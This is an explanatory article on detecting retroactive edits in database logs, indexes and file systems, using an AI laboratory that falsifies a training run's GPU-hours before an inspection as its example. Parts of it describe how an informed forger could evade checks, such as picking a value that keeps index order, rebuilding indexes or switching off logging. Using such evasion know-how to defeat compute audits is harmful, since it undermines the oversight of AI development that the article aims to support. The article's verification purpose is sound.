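# Forensic traces of retroactive editing in logs, databases and file systems

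## What retroactive editing is and why storage keeps traces of it

Retroactive editing means changing a stored record after the event it describes, so that the new version passes for the original. For example, someone might lower a figure in an old set of accounts or change the time of an entry in a door log. The new number leaves no erasure mark on the screen, but the software and hardware that hold the record also write copies, counters, timestamps and lists of recent changes for other purposes. An edit to the visible record usually leaves some of this other data unchanged. Examiners in digital forensics, the branch of forensic science that works on stored data, look for places where the two no longer agree.

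Suppose an AI laboratory keeps a table of every training job it runs. Row 48,213 records a job of 12,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). Three weeks before an inspection, somebody changes the figure to 1,200.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a rule that would require high-risk organisations to keep auditable records, including records of compute workloads, and give selected ones to inspectors on request. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require approval and monitoring for any training run above 10^22 arithmetic operations. A run of 12,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip at 40% utilisation uses roughly 1.7 × 10^22 operations, so it would need approval. If someone edited the record to show 1,200 hours, the run would appear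 to fall below the threshold.

### Four layers between a program and its storage

The simplest of these records is a log, which the *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, defines as a record of events within an organisation's computing assets. A log is often a plain text file to which a program adds one line per event, such as a job starting, a job finishing or a user logging in, and earlier lines should never change.

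Unlike a log, a database table holds the present state of something in rows and columns, and changing a row is routine. Programs do this by sending queries to a database engine, such as PostgreSQL or MySQL, which reads and writes the data. Logs and tables are both stored as files, which are managed by a part of the operating system called the file system. It divides the storage device into blocks and records which blocks belong to each file, along with the file's name, size and time of last change.

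A single event tends to leave traces in several places. *Reasoning about artefact tampering* (Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh, 2026) uses the example of a toy system, an electronic door lock with one text log and one small database. Registering a new user changes both files, so a forger who removes the user from the database must also alter the log to hide the registration. The lock also tracks how far the door swings open but writes the angle to neither file, so it cannot be recovered from them.

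The figure in row 48,213 went through four layers on its way to storage. The first was an application, the laboratory's job scheduler, which counted the hours, probably wrote a line in its own log, and sent the total to the database engine. The engine recorded the change in its write-ahead log, where a database writes each change before applying it to the main data files. It then put the row in the table's file and updated any index, a sorted list of values that speeds up searches. The file system assigned blocks to those files, updated their timestamps and perhaps noted the change in its journal, a short log of its recent changes kept for crash recovery or change tracking. Finally, the device stored the bits. A solid-state drive normally writes the new version of a block to fresh memory cells, and the old version remains until a later clean-up erases it.

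No layer routinely checks its bookkeeping against that of the others, so a contradiction between them can go unnoticed. After the edit, the old figure might survive in any of the four layers.

| Layer | What it keeps for its own use | Where 12,000 might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Scheduler log, usage reports, exported spreadsheets | A log line or report from before the edit |
| Database engine | Write-ahead log, indexes, outdated row versions | The log entry for the original row; an old version of the row still in the table's file |
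| File system | Timestamps, journal, snapshots (preserved views of the files at one moment) | A snapshot from before the edit; blocks that once belonged to a deleted file |
| Storage device | Map from block numbers to physical memory cells | Cells that the drive has not yet erased |

Timestamps and journals seldom contain the number itself. They can show when a file last changed, but how useful that is as evidence depends on the file. A June change to a log that the laboratory closed at the end of March is hard to explain, whereas a recent timestamp on a job table that gains rows every day is almost no evidence of retroactive editing.

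### Why the extra data exists

Much of this redundancy exists because computers crash, and most of it was not designed as evidence. If the power fails while a database is updating a table, the file on disk may hold a mixture of old and new data. The engine guards against this by recording the intended change in a log first. After a crash, it replays the log entries made since its last checkpoint, the last point at which the data files were known to be in order. The PostgreSQL manual chapter *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* states that the log records every change to the data files and exists "primarily for crash-safety purposes".

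Speed is another reason. With a write-ahead log, only the log has to reach the disk when a change becomes final, and the scattered pages of the table can be written later. Postgres Pro's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, from a company that sells a version of PostgreSQL, says this greatly reduces the number of disk writes. Indexes exist for speed too, and each one duplicates some of the table's values. Marking a row as deleted is also quicker than wiping it, and the engines that Stahlberg, Miklau and Levine (2007) examined in *Threats to Privacy in the Forensic Analysis of Database Systems* mostly just marked the rows.

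The write-ahead log is also used for backup. An administrator who has a full copy of the database and every later piece of the log can restore the database to any moment since the copy, and a second machine that continuously receives the log can keep a nearly current duplicate. In his slide deck *The Wonderful World of WAL*, last updated in March 2026, the long-standing PostgreSQL developer Bruce Momjian lists crash recovery, point-in-time recovery and two kinds of replication as uses of the log, but not auditing.

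Because of this history, an examiner can't count on the evidence being there. PostgreSQL by default creates only a few log files, normally of 16 megabytes each, and reuses them once their contents are older than the last checkpoint. On a busy server, the entry for row 48,213 could be overwritten long before anyone looked for it. Some engineers also want to eliminate remnants, which are old data that stays on storage after deletion until something overwrites it. Stahlberg and colleagues regarded remnants as a threat to privacy, because a hospital or bank that deletes a record reasonably expects it to be gone. They built secure deletion into MySQL to show that a database engine could remove remnants with little or no loss of speed. Future versions of the software an examiner studies might therefore not leave them.

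Miklau, Levine and Stahlberg (2007) argue in *Securing history* that a single leftover value can breach somebody's privacy, while holding people to account usually takes fairly complete evidence. Retroactive edits fall somewhere in between. One surviving 12,000 contradicts the 1,200 in the table, and the examiner can ask about it without having the rest of the history. Clearing the laboratory is much harder, because an honest laboratory and a very good forger would both have files without contradictions.

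One advantage of the leftovers as evidence is that most people never see them. Miklau and colleagues found that SQL, the language programs use to query a database, does not reliably show what the files contain. A forger who changes row 48,213 and then queries the table will see only 1,200. *Towards a Forensic-Aware Database Solution* (2014) uses this hidden data to locate unauthorised changes. It builds an audit trail from the transaction and replication data that an engine keeps for its own recovery, which people generally cannot read without special tools.

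### What counts as a retroactive edit

A retroactive edit is a change that someone makes to a stored record after the event the record describes, intending the altered version to pass as the original.

If an engineer had rigged the scheduler's counter to write 1,200 from the start, the record would be false, but nobody would have edited it, and no storage layer would ever have held the number 12,000. Storage forensics would reveal very little in that case, so an inspector would need an independent measure of the work, such as the electricity the chips drew.

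A legitimate correction can leave exactly the same data behind as a deceptive edit. If a job used 1,200 GPU-hours and somebody had typed an extra zero, fixing the mistake would record the same change in the write-ahead log and leave the old row in the same place. The difference is intent, and Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, come to a similar view after reviewing 123 papers on anti-forensics, or attempts to frustrate an examination. They conclude that the techniques are neutral and that what matters is whether someone uses them to deceive. Traces can establish that 12,000 became 1,200, and often when. To work out why, an examiner has to look at how the person made the change. An honest operator would normally leave a dated note or add a correcting entry beside the old one, and would have little reason to make the change quietly three weeks before an inspection.

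Evidence can look forged even when nobody has tampered with it. In *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction*, Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger (2024) distinguish tampering from three other causes. Over time, logs of limited size overwrite their oldest entries and clocks drift. Investigators can contaminate the evidence themselves, since starting up a seized computer the wrong way can alter a great many timestamps. They may also not know what a new software version normally writes. For example, a forger may have dated a file 1 January 1970, but Unix computers count time from that date, so a program that never set the date would produce the same result.

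Neale and colleagues criticise the loose and conflicting terms used to describe tampering, under which partly obliterating a piece of data counts as destruction by one description and arguably not by another. They prefer a 2006 classification with four categories: destroying evidence, hiding it, eliminating its source and counterfeiting it. A retroactive edit is counterfeiting, though a forger may also use the other methods to conceal it. In the review by Schneider, Ramming and colleagues, falsification or manipulation of data was the most common subject, covered in 42 of the 123 papers.

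### First-order and second-order traces

A trace is any stored data that shows, or helps to show, that an edit took place. Forensic theorists sometimes use the word more broadly. Vanini and colleagues adopt a definition that covers every modification an event causes, whether or not anybody observes it, and they add that examiners see only some aspects of those modifications. An examiner who finds no trace may therefore have lacked the right tool to detect one.

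*Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (Vanini, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) draws a useful division between kinds of trace, based on a study of students altering a running computer. A first-order trace is a contradiction within the edited data, or between it and other data that should agree with it. Suppose row 48,213 also records the number of chips as 500 and the running time as 24 hours. Their product is 12,000, which no longer matches the total in the row. An untouched line in the scheduler's log that contradicts the row would also be a first-order trace, as would a row out of sequence. Many tables give each new row a higher number than the last, so the dates should rise with the numbers, and a changed date may break that pattern.

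A second-order trace is a sign left by the act of editing itself, such as a database tool that appeared on the server that week, a command in an administrator's history, or a login at an hour when nobody was on shift. It need not reveal anything about GPU-hours, but it shows that someone had the means to make a change and was at the machine at the time. This is weaker evidence than a surviving 12,000, but harder for the forger to anticipate. Removing the trace is another act on the same machine and may leave a further trace.

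### Live editing, offline editing and the informed forger

How many of these signs appear depends a good deal on how the forger works. In live editing, the forger changes data while the system is running and recording activity. In offline editing, which Vanini, Gruber and colleagues call dead tampering, the forger changes the stored bits while that system is off.

Neither editing a running database nor editing its files offline is clearly safer for a forger. When someone changes a row through the running database, the engine updates the indexes to match, but it also records the change in the write-ahead log, and the operating system may log the session. Working offline avoids those new entries, but the forger has to update the indexes and checksums by hand, and any that they overlook become first-order traces. The server also has to be off during the edit, and other machines may have recorded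 that. Practitioners disagree about how these risks balance out. In interviews for *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments*, by Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022), one of the two top teams in a forensics competition thought it easier to add false data on a live system than to a disk image afterwards, and did not believe that either method could produce a perfect forgery. The other top team thought a perfect forgery possible.

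How well evidence resists alteration also depends on who the forger is. Vanini and colleagues list seven properties that affect this resistance, including whether users can see the evidence, whether they have permission to change it and whether the machine has software that can edit it. They intend their simple scoring for mainstream investigations without highly advanced attackers. Many of the properties offer little protection against an informed forger, meaning one with administrator rights, time and knowledge of what examiners look for. Such a forger can override permissions and find hidden files. It is sensible to assume an informed forger when inspecting an AI laboratory, however honest the laboratory may be, because it owns the machines and can hire former forensic examiners.

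When forensic examiners seize a disk, they usually copy it and compute a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes, so that anyone can later confirm that the copy is intact. As Schneider, Düsel and colleagues point out, this protects the evidence only from that moment on, and the forger in the example finished three weeks earlier. A digest of row 48,213 from the day the job ended would have exposed the change, provided an outside custodian, a party the laboratory does not control, held it. The forger could not have replaced that digest using administrator rights over the laboratory's own machines.

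## Database transaction logs and write-ahead logs

If no outside custodian holds a digest of row 48,213, the database's write-ahead log is a good place for an examiner to start. It often contains both the old figure and the new one, but on a busy server with default settings the entry can disappear within an hour.

### How PostgreSQL would process the edit

Suppose the laboratory keeps its job table in PostgreSQL, and the forger changes the figure by live editing, with an ordinary update query. PostgreSQL stores a table as a series of pages, normally 8 kilobytes each, and first loads the page with row 48,213 into memory. It then adds a second version of the row, containing 1,200, and marks the first version, which still contains 12,000, as outdated. According to PostgreSQL's *Database Page Layout*, each version has a header with the numbers of the transaction that inserted it and any transaction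 that deleted it. A transaction is a group of changes that the engine applies either completely or not at all.

The engine then adds a record of the change to the log. When the forger commits the transaction, making it final, the engine flushes the log, which forces the record from memory to disk. By default, PostgreSQL reports success only after this step. The changed page can stay in memory longer.

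A changed page reaches the disk by the end of the next checkpoint. PostgreSQL's *WAL Configuration* gives the default interval between checkpoints as five minutes, or less if the log is about to exceed 1 GB. After each checkpoint, the server deletes the older log files or renames them for reuse. A renamed file keeps its old contents until the server overwrites them.

PostgreSQL's write-ahead log can preserve the value that a retroactive edit replaced. The log record of an update mainly describes the new row, but the first time a page changes after a checkpoint, PostgreSQL by default logs the entire page, in case a power failure leaves the copy on disk half-written. A retroactive edit will usually trigger this, because old rows tend to sit among other old rows that are rarely changed. If a forger changes a value in an old row, say row 48,213, from 12,000 to 1,200, the update is probably the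 first change to that page since the last checkpoint, and the logged page would include the previous version of the row, with the 12,000.

### Log sequence numbers

Each record in the log has a log sequence number, which rises with every new record. PostgreSQL's *WAL Internals* defines this number as a byte offset into the log. PostgreSQL also stores a sequence number at the top of each data page, giving the position just after the log record for that page's latest change. An examiner can therefore look up the record just before that position and check that it concerns that page.

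The stamp also gives a rough date for the page's last change. Suppose the server writes 40 GB of log a day and, on the day of the inspection, the log has advanced 840 GB past the stamp on the page with row 48,213. That page last changed about 21 days earlier (840 / 40). If the neighboring pages last changed months ago, the examiner has good reason to look more closely. The rate of logging varies, so a firmer date requires log positions with known dates, such as those in reliably dated log files.

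A recent stamp is fairly weak evidence on its own, because routine maintenance also changes pages. The transaction numbers in the row headers are more specific. After the edit, row 48,213 would have a much higher number than the rows the scheduler added in the same week, but an honest correction would have the same effect.

### PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite compared

InnoDB, the component that normally reads and writes MySQL's tables, keeps a redo log for crash recovery. The MySQL server also writes a binary log, which replicas (machines that keep a copy of the database) read to make the same changes.

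The redo log is the closer equivalent of PostgreSQL's write-ahead log. MySQL's *Redo Log* describes about 32 files, totaling 100 MB by default, that InnoDB reuses as checkpoints advance. Each file covers a known range of log sequence numbers.

*Towards a Forensic-Aware Database Solution* describes two formats for MySQL's binary log. The first records the SQL statement, so an examiner might find an instruction to set row 48,213 to 1,200 but not the earlier value. The second, which is the default in current versions, records the changed rows, and an update entry normally contains the row before and after the change. Each entry also has a timestamp and the identity of the server where the change began.

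By default, MySQL removes binary log files after 30 days. MySQL's *WL#10478* explains that the developers chose this limit to stop old logs from wasting disk space. Versions before 8.0.1 did not remove the files automatically. If the laboratory used MySQL with the default settings, an edit made three weeks before the inspection would still be in the binary log, unless somebody had removed it.

SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside other programs, uses a write-ahead log only if the program enables it. SQLite then writes new versions of whole pages to a separate file and copies them into the main database at a checkpoint. Until then, the main file still has the old versions.

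| Log | What it stores | Can an examiner recover the old value? | Default lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL write-ahead log | Changes to pages, plus a full copy of a page at its first change after a checkpoint | Often, from the full copy or from the record of the original entry | Until the server recycles the file, often within minutes or hours |
| InnoDB redo log | Changes to pages, including the saved old values that InnoDB needs to undo a transaction | Yes for an update; for a deletion, usually only the row's key | Until about 100 MB of newer log replaces it |
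| MySQL binary log | SQL statements or changed rows | Yes in the default row form; no from a statement alone | 30 days |
| SQLite write-ahead log | New versions of whole pages | Sometimes, from an earlier copy of the page | Until SQLite overwrites the file, or deletes it when the last program closes the database |

### Rebuilding old values from InnoDB's redo log

In *InnoDB Database Forensics* (2012), Frühwirt, Kieseberg and colleagues worked out the layout of the redo log and built a prototype that turns its bytes back into SQL statements.

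Their method works because InnoDB must be able to cancel an unfinished transaction. When someone updates a row, InnoDB saves the old value first and also records this copy in the redo log so that it survives a crash. An update therefore leaves one log entry with the old value and another with the new row. In their worked example, Frühwirt and colleagues took an entry from a small table of fruit names, found that it referred to the row with key 4, and decoded the overwritten value as "apple". The same steps applied to the laboratory's table would give the key 48,213, the GPU-hours column and the old value of 12,000. The entry also identifies the previous transaction that changed the row, so an examiner can put successive edits in order.

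The log holds less information about deletions. The entry for a deleted row gives its key but not its other contents, which the examiner would have to find in an earlier entry or elsewhere. The prototype also needs the table's definition to interpret the bytes, and it assumes that nobody has added or removed columns. It uses layouts from MySQL versions of the early 2010s, so it would need updating for a current version.

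Frühwirt and colleagues extended the work in 2013 and measured how long a log entry survived. They repeatedly added small records to a table until the first one no longer appeared in the log files. With two log files of 5 MB each, the default at the time, they could insert about 80,000 records before the first was overwritten, which is roughly 130 bytes of log per insertion. Today's default of 100 MB would last for about 800,000 such insertions, and fewer if the rows were larger. *Forensic analysis of SQL server transaction* (2023) covers how to reconstruct past actions from the transaction log of another engine, Microsoft's SQL Server.

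### How much log to keep

At 40 GB a day, a PostgreSQL server fills 2,560 log files of 16 MB each, or one every 34 seconds. Keeping 1 GB of log therefore preserves 36 minutes of activity. The period can be shorter, because PostgreSQL reuses only as many old files as it estimates it will need before the next checkpoint and deletes the rest. With a checkpoint every five minutes, it would need only about 140 MB.

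InnoDB's redo log size limits are also far too small to hold three weeks of changes at this rate. On a server that runs only MySQL, an optional setting automatically sizes the redo log at half a gigabyte per logical processor, up to 16 GB, according to Oracle's *MySQL 8.4 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 8.4*.

| Log kept | Period covered at 40 GB a day |
|---|---|
| 100 MB (InnoDB's default) | 3.5 minutes |
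| 1 GB | 36 minutes |
| 16 GB (the most that InnoDB's automatic setting allows) | 9.6 hours |
| 128 GB (InnoDB's maximum) | 3.2 days |
| 840 GB | 3 weeks |
| 29 TB | 2 years |

Twenty-nine terabytes is very little for an organisation that trains large AI models, but somebody has to decide to keep the log. PostgreSQL archives the log, copying each completed file elsewhere before reusing it, only if an administrator turns archiving on. The server must also log enough detail. The lowest logging level does not record enough to restore the database to a past moment, according to postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for PostgreSQL settings.

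MySQL's redo log archiving is off by default and saves log records only while a backup is running. The backup program then deletes the archive, so an inspector would rely on the binary log for a long history of a MySQL database.

An administrator can shrink a PostgreSQL archive considerably by turning off the full-page copies. An examiner with a complete archive and an old backup could still recover the 12,000 by replaying the changes. But if only a fragment of the log from around the time of the edit survived, the full-page copy might be the only part containing the old figure.

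### Edits that never enter the log

Offline editing bypasses the database engine, so it leaves no record in the log, however long the laboratory keeps it.

A long log still helps to expose the edit. The page now contains 1,200, but no log record accounts for that figure. If the forger leaves the page's sequence number alone, it still points to a record from months ago. If the forger changes it, the new number has to point to a record that matches the page. An examiner can restore an old backup on a separate machine, replay the archived log and compare the result with the laboratory's files. *Towards a Forensic-Aware Database Solution* proposes a byte-by-byte comparison of this kind, using a cryptographically signed log, so that the examiner can locate the altered data and detect changes to the log.

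That proposal assumes that two kinds of administrator have separate powers. One can alter any file but can't query the database or take full control of the server. The other can run any query and change the logging settings but can only read the files. An informed forger at an AI laboratory may well have both sets of powers. The paper also acknowledges that someone could make a change and reverse it between two checks, and it recommends checking at random times. This weakness matters less for an inspection, because a false figure has to be in place when the inspector arrives.

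A replica can preserve the old figure after an offline edit, since the change does not pass through the log that feeds the replica. But if somebody later makes an ordinary change to another row on the same page, the engine may log the whole page, including the forged 1,200. According to *Database Recovery in PostgreSQL*, part of interdb.jp's online guide to the engine's internals, replay writes such a copy over the existing page whatever its sequence number. The replica would then show 1,200 as well. An archive of the log would still hold evidence of the edit, because two copies of the same page would show different values for row 48,213 with no logged update to that row between them.

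### What an administrator can do to the log

In their first paper, Frühwirt and colleagues argued that redo logs are especially useful when the administrator is the suspect. An administrator can easily change an ordinary audit log, but the redo log is a compact binary file that is difficult to alter undetected. *MemTraceDB* (Nissan, 2025) is much less optimistic and assumes an attacker with administrator rights who can alter logs, delete them or temporarily suspend logging.

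The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Nissan agrees that changing individual records in a write-ahead log is normally difficult. But an administrator can hide an edit without changing any log records, because they control whether the server keeps a log and for how long. MySQL, for instance, lets a suitably privileged account switch off redo logging, a feature meant for loading data into a new server. InnoDB's log blocks have checksums, but these guard against disk errors and use no secret key, so someone with the right software could recalculate them.

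PostgreSQL does not log manual changes to its configuration files, so an examiner needs other evidence to determine whether archiving was on at a given time. Missing log files can be evidence of tampering, but the examiner cannot tell from their absence what the forger changed.

Nissan's alternative is MemTraceDB, a tool that searches a copy of MySQL's memory for recent queries and the users connected at the time. It can find queries that were never logged. In Nissan's experiments, one area of memory held about 9,997 queries before it ran out of room. A server handling ten queries a second would fill it in around 17 minutes.

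This could work well for an investigator who arrives quickly, but traces of an edit from three weeks ago would survive only if someone had been saving copies of memory all along. The copies in the experiments were usually between 2.1 and 2.6 GB. Saving one every 17 minutes would take about 200 GB a day, five times as much as the log in the example. The laboratory would also have to make the copies on its own machines, where the forger is an administrator.

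### Replicas and archives outside the laboratory

A replica held by another organisation is of limited use against live editing because it is kept up to date, and would normally replace 12,000 with 1,200 soon after the laboratory's server did. But if the other organisation keeps the log it has received, the forger cannot tamper with that log.

An outside custodian who holds a full backup of the database and every later log file can restore the database to the evening before the edit and to the following morning, and query row 48,213 in both. At 40 GB of log a day, the file containing the forger's update would be ready to send within about 34 seconds. A quieter server might take hours to fill a file, but PostgreSQL can send incomplete files at a set interval, and a minute or so is reasonable according to its manual. The manual also advises setting up the archive so that existing files cannot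 be overwritten, but an administrator could remove that rule if the laboratory kept the archive itself.

PostgreSQL also starts a new timeline, a separately numbered series of log files, when someone restores the database to an earlier moment and continues from there. It writes a history file showing where and when the new series branched off. A forger who rewound the database to replace part of its history would therefore produce log files with a new timeline number. The forger could alter the copies on the laboratory's machines, but not those that had already reached the custodian.

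However, the laboratory's server still produces the log, so the custodian depends on the laboratory to send the real one. A forger could stop the transfers, which would leave a gap, or the laboratory could run a decoy database and send its log instead. The custodian would need a way to check that the log came from the system that schedules the jobs. Confidentiality is also a problem, because the archived log contains effectively everything in the database, and an AI laboratory may not want to give an outside party the details of every experiment it has run.

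## Deleted records and mismatched indexes

The database's own files may still contain the figure of 12,000 GPU-hours after the log entry for row 48,213 is gone. Deleting or updating a row often leaves its old bytes in place for a while, and any index on the GPU-hours column has its own copy of the figure. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers at DePaul University in Chicago and the company Grier Forensics measured how long such copies last and built tools to find them.

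### How a page stores its rows

*Database forensic analysis through internal structure carving* (Wagner, Rasin and Grier, 2015) compared eight database engines and found that their pages all have the same three main parts: a header, a row directory and the rows. The header identifies the page and, in most engines, the table it belongs to. The directory lists where each row starts. In PostgreSQL, the header is 24 bytes and each directory entry is 4 bytes. The directory grows from the front of the page and the rows from the back, with free space in between.

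An engine can therefore find a row from its page number and its slot in the directory. If 85 rows fit on a page, row 48,213 is in slot 18 of page 567, counting pages from zero. An index on GPU-hours would have an entry pairing the value 12,000 with that location.

Wagner, Rasin and Grier (2016) examined six database engines in *Database image content explorer* and found that none erases a deleted row's contents by default. SQL Server and DB2 blank the row's directory entry, while Oracle, MySQL, PostgreSQL and SQLite change a few marker bytes in the row.

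An update is more likely to destroy the old value. In most engines, a new version that is no longer than the old one overwrites it. An integer column typically uses the same number of bytes for 1,200 as for 12,000, so in SQL Server, Oracle or MySQL the edit would wipe the old figure from the table's page. (The copy that Oracle and MySQL save for undoing the transaction does not last long.)

Unlike engines that overwrite rows in place, PostgreSQL keeps the outdated version of a row beside the new one. Wagner and colleagues list it among the engines that overwrite, which does not fit its documented row format. They may have been seeing the results of its automatic clean-up.

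### How long the old bytes last

PostgreSQL can compact a crowded page when a query reads it, moving the live rows together and often overwriting the dead ones. A background process called vacuum does this across the whole table and also removes index entries that point to dead rows. By default, vacuum starts once dead rows make up about a fifth of the table. One forged row would not trigger it, but routine updates to other jobs eventually would. MySQL has a similar process, purge, which removes deleted rows and saved old values once no open transaction needs them. The bytes can stay on the page after a purge until new data overwrites them.

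Wagner and colleagues measured the survival of deleted rows by deleting 1,000 rows from tables of 20,000 and then inserting new ones. The deleted rows were scattered across the table in one version of the test and adjacent in the other.

| Engine and position of the 1,000 deleted rows | Recovered after 1,000 insertions | Recovered after 2,000 insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, scattered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
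| Oracle, adjacent | 8 | 8 |
| SQL Server, scattered | 416 | 394 |
| SQL Server, adjacent | 354 | 12 |

Deleted records survived well in Oracle in the scattered case because, by default, Oracle reuses the space on a page only once the page is less than 39% full. Deleting one job from a large table, as a forger might, closely resembles that case.

Updated rows were harder to recover. After 1,000 scattered updates, the researchers recovered 121 complete old rows in DB2 and 137 in PostgreSQL. After another 1,000 updates, they recovered 125 in DB2 and 92 in PostgreSQL.

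Old values survived much better in indexes. In a SQL Server table of 30,000 customers, Wagner and colleagues deleted or changed rows until none had its original region. They could still recover 7,186 of the 17,980 index entries (40%) for the three regions they tracked. They conclude that old index entries generally survive until someone rebuilds the index or makes massive changes to the table. That overstates how long entries last in PostgreSQL, where vacuum removes index entries that point to dead rows.

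Some engines can also overwrite deleted data. SQLite's secure-delete setting does this with zeros, but *DF-Toolkit* (Wagner, Rasin and colleagues, 2020) showed that the setting does not destroy records deleted before it was turned on. It also misses some pages that SQLite has already released to the operating system.

### Carving a page

An ordinary query won't return any of these remnants, so examiners use carving, which means rebuilding records from raw storage without the database engine that wrote them. The DePaul tools work roughly as follows:

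1. The tool loads made-up rows into a test copy of the engine and studies the resulting files to learn the page layout. Most versions of an engine share a layout, but PostgreSQL's changed in several ways between versions 7.3 and 8.4.
2. It scans the evidence, which can be a database file or a copy of a whole disk, for the bytes that identify one of that engine's pages.
3. It reads each page's header to find out which table or index the page came from.
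4. It follows the directory to each row and notes any deletion mark. Where the engine has blanked a directory entry, the tool searches between the neighboring rows for something with the structure of a row.
5. It groups the pages and compares them with the engine's own list of tables, which can reveal pages from a table that somebody has dropped.

For row 48,213 in PostgreSQL, the output might contain a live version with the value 1,200 and a dead version with the value 12,000. The 2015 tool processed between 5.5 and 26.5 megabytes a second, so a terabyte of database pages would take between 10 and 50 hours. A job table of 50,000 rows would occupy only about 5 megabytes.

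A dead row may hold a value that the official record never contained. When Wagner and colleagues inserted 1,000 rows into an Oracle table and then cancelled the transaction, they recovered all 1,000 from the disk. If the scheduler had written 12,000 by mistake and cancelled the change a moment later, the examiner would find the same figure with the same deletion mark.

### Comparing carved rows with the audit log

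Investigators can separate routine changes from suspicious ones by checking them against the audit log, a list of the commands that users have run. *Carving database storage to detect and trace security breaches* (Wagner, Rasin and colleagues, 2017) describes DBDetective, a tool designed to do this. It addresses live editing by an administrator who switches off the audit log, makes a change and switches it on again, or who deletes the log entry later.

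DBDetective first carves deleted and live rows from storage. It compares each deleted row with the conditions of the logged deletions, and each live row with the logged insertions. It then checks whether a logged update could have turned an unexplained deleted row into an unexplained live one, and flags any rows that are still unexplained.

The researchers tested this on a MySQL table of 100,000 rows. They deleted two rows with a command they then removed from the log, and ten more with a command they left in. The tool recovered all twelve but flagged only one of the two hidden deletions, because the other row happened to meet the condition of the logged command. One unexplained row is enough to reveal a problem, but a forger who changes only one row might escape detection in the same way.

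They then overwrote the flagged row with new data. Two of the table's indexes still contained the row's old values, and the tool used these to rebuild part of the row and flag it again.

A test in Oracle is closer to the edit to row 48,213. The researchers changed a number in one row from 1 to 777 and removed the command from the log. Oracle overwrote the 1 in the table but left it in the column's index. After three rounds of deletions and insertions, DBDetective could still match the old index value to the live row and identify a hidden update. An index on GPU-hours could expose the laboratory in the same way if it had entries for both 12,000 and 1,200 pointing to row 48,213 and the log had no command to account for the change.

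The method needs an audit log that covers every legitimate change since the table began, or since an earlier copy of the storage that the examiner trusts. The 2017 version handled only updates that set a column to a fixed value, so a scheduler that adds to a running total would produce many false alarms until someone extended the tool. If the forger restores the audit log but adds a plausible correction to it, DBDetective will find no unexplained change to flag, although the examiner can then ask about the correction.

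### Comparing an index with its table

After an offline edit that changes the table but not the index, slot 18 of page 567 in the table contains 1,200, while the index entry for that slot still contains 12,000. Vacuum will not remove this first-order trace, because the engine treats both the row and the index entry as current.

*Detecting Database File Tampering through Page Carving* (Wagner, Rasin and colleagues, 2018) describes DBStorageAuditor, a tool built to find such contradictions. It looks for an index entry that matches each table row's location and value, and checks that the location given in each index entry contains something with the structure of a row.

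They tested it on a 2.4-gigabyte PostgreSQL table with four indexes, making three kinds of change directly in the files:

- They added five rows. The tool found that none of them had an entry in any index.
- They changed the revenue figure in 41 rows. An ordinary index on revenue exposed 40 of the changes, and a special index exposed all 41.
- They overwrote 3,085 rows with zeros. Each of the four indexes still had 3,085 entries that pointed to the empty spaces, and the researchers used these to rebuild the indexed part of every missing row.

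Results for Oracle and MySQL were very similar. The tool could not assess columns without an index, and a laboratory may have no operational reason to index GPU-hours.

An inspector might notice this kind of forgery even without carving. After the researchers added the five rows, PostgreSQL gave two different totals for one day's revenue, depending on whether it used the index or read the whole table. At the laboratory, a search for jobs of more than 10,000 GPU-hours could return row 48,213 when it used the index but not when it read the whole table.

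PostgreSQL does not compare indexes with tables during normal operation, but it has an optional check that every row in a table appears in the index. That check would report that the entry pairing 1,200 with row 48,213's location was missing. *doc: document indexallkeysmatch parameter for amcheck*, a patch by Borodin (July 2026), describes a proposed check in the other direction, from each index entry to its row. Both checks save time by using a compact summary of the data, and if they have enough memory, each has up to about a 2% chance of missing any one inconsistency. An inspector would do better to run them on a copy of the files with separate PostgreSQL software, since a forger could have altered the laboratory's.

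### Whether a forger can alter the index too

Wagner and colleagues argue that an index is much harder to alter convincingly than a table. An index keeps its values sorted, so changing 12,000 to 1,200 in place might leave the new value out of order between 11,900 and 12,100. Moving the entry to its proper position leaves an unnatural gap and may require changes to several linked pages. The database engine may also have a newer copy of an index page in memory and later write it over the forgery.

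This last difficulty disappears if the database is shut down, as it was in the researchers' tests. The ordering is an obstacle only if the forged value has to move past another value in the index. Large training runs are rare, so the largest values may be far apart. At the same utilisation as before, the 10^22 threshold corresponds to about 7,000 GPU-hours. If the laboratory's next-largest job took 6,500 GPU-hours, a forger could change 12,000 to 6,900 in both the table and the index, which would put the job below the threshold and leave every entry in order.

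The researchers anticipated this problem and tested it with one of their 41 changes. They raised a revenue figure from 3,271,986 to 3,271,987 in both the table and the ordinary index. The special index revealed the change because it stored a hash of each figure, a scrambled value that puts neighboring figures in unrelated positions.

Their defence assumes that the forger is a system administrator who can edit files but does not know the hash function and cannot run privileged database commands. An informed forger at an AI laboratory could well know the function and have those privileges. The database stores the function's definition, and rebuilding an index is routine maintenance that makes it match whatever the table now contains. Index comparison is therefore strong evidence against a careless forger or one with limited rights, but an informed forger can get past it.

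An examiner generally cannot use the shape of an index to prove that somebody deleted an entry. Most indexes are B+-trees, in which each page branches to several others, and the branching depends partly on the order of past changes. However, *Structural Limitations of B+-Tree Forensics* proves that almost every form of B+-tree can result from insertions alone.

An old index may be recoverable after a rebuild. Wagner and colleagues wiped 829 rows from a table of about 2,000 and then rebuilt one of its indexes in three engines. In Oracle, all ten pages of the old index remained in the database file, including the pointers to the wiped rows. In MySQL, two of the five pages with index entries remained. PostgreSQL put the new index in a separate file and returned the old one's space to the file system, so nothing was left in the database's own files.

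### Deleted files and modern storage

When a file system deletes a file, it normally marks the file's blocks as free without erasing their contents. This unallocated space can contain old index files, exported tables or entire earlier copies of a database. Examiners recovered old database versions in the Moscow anti-doping laboratory case.

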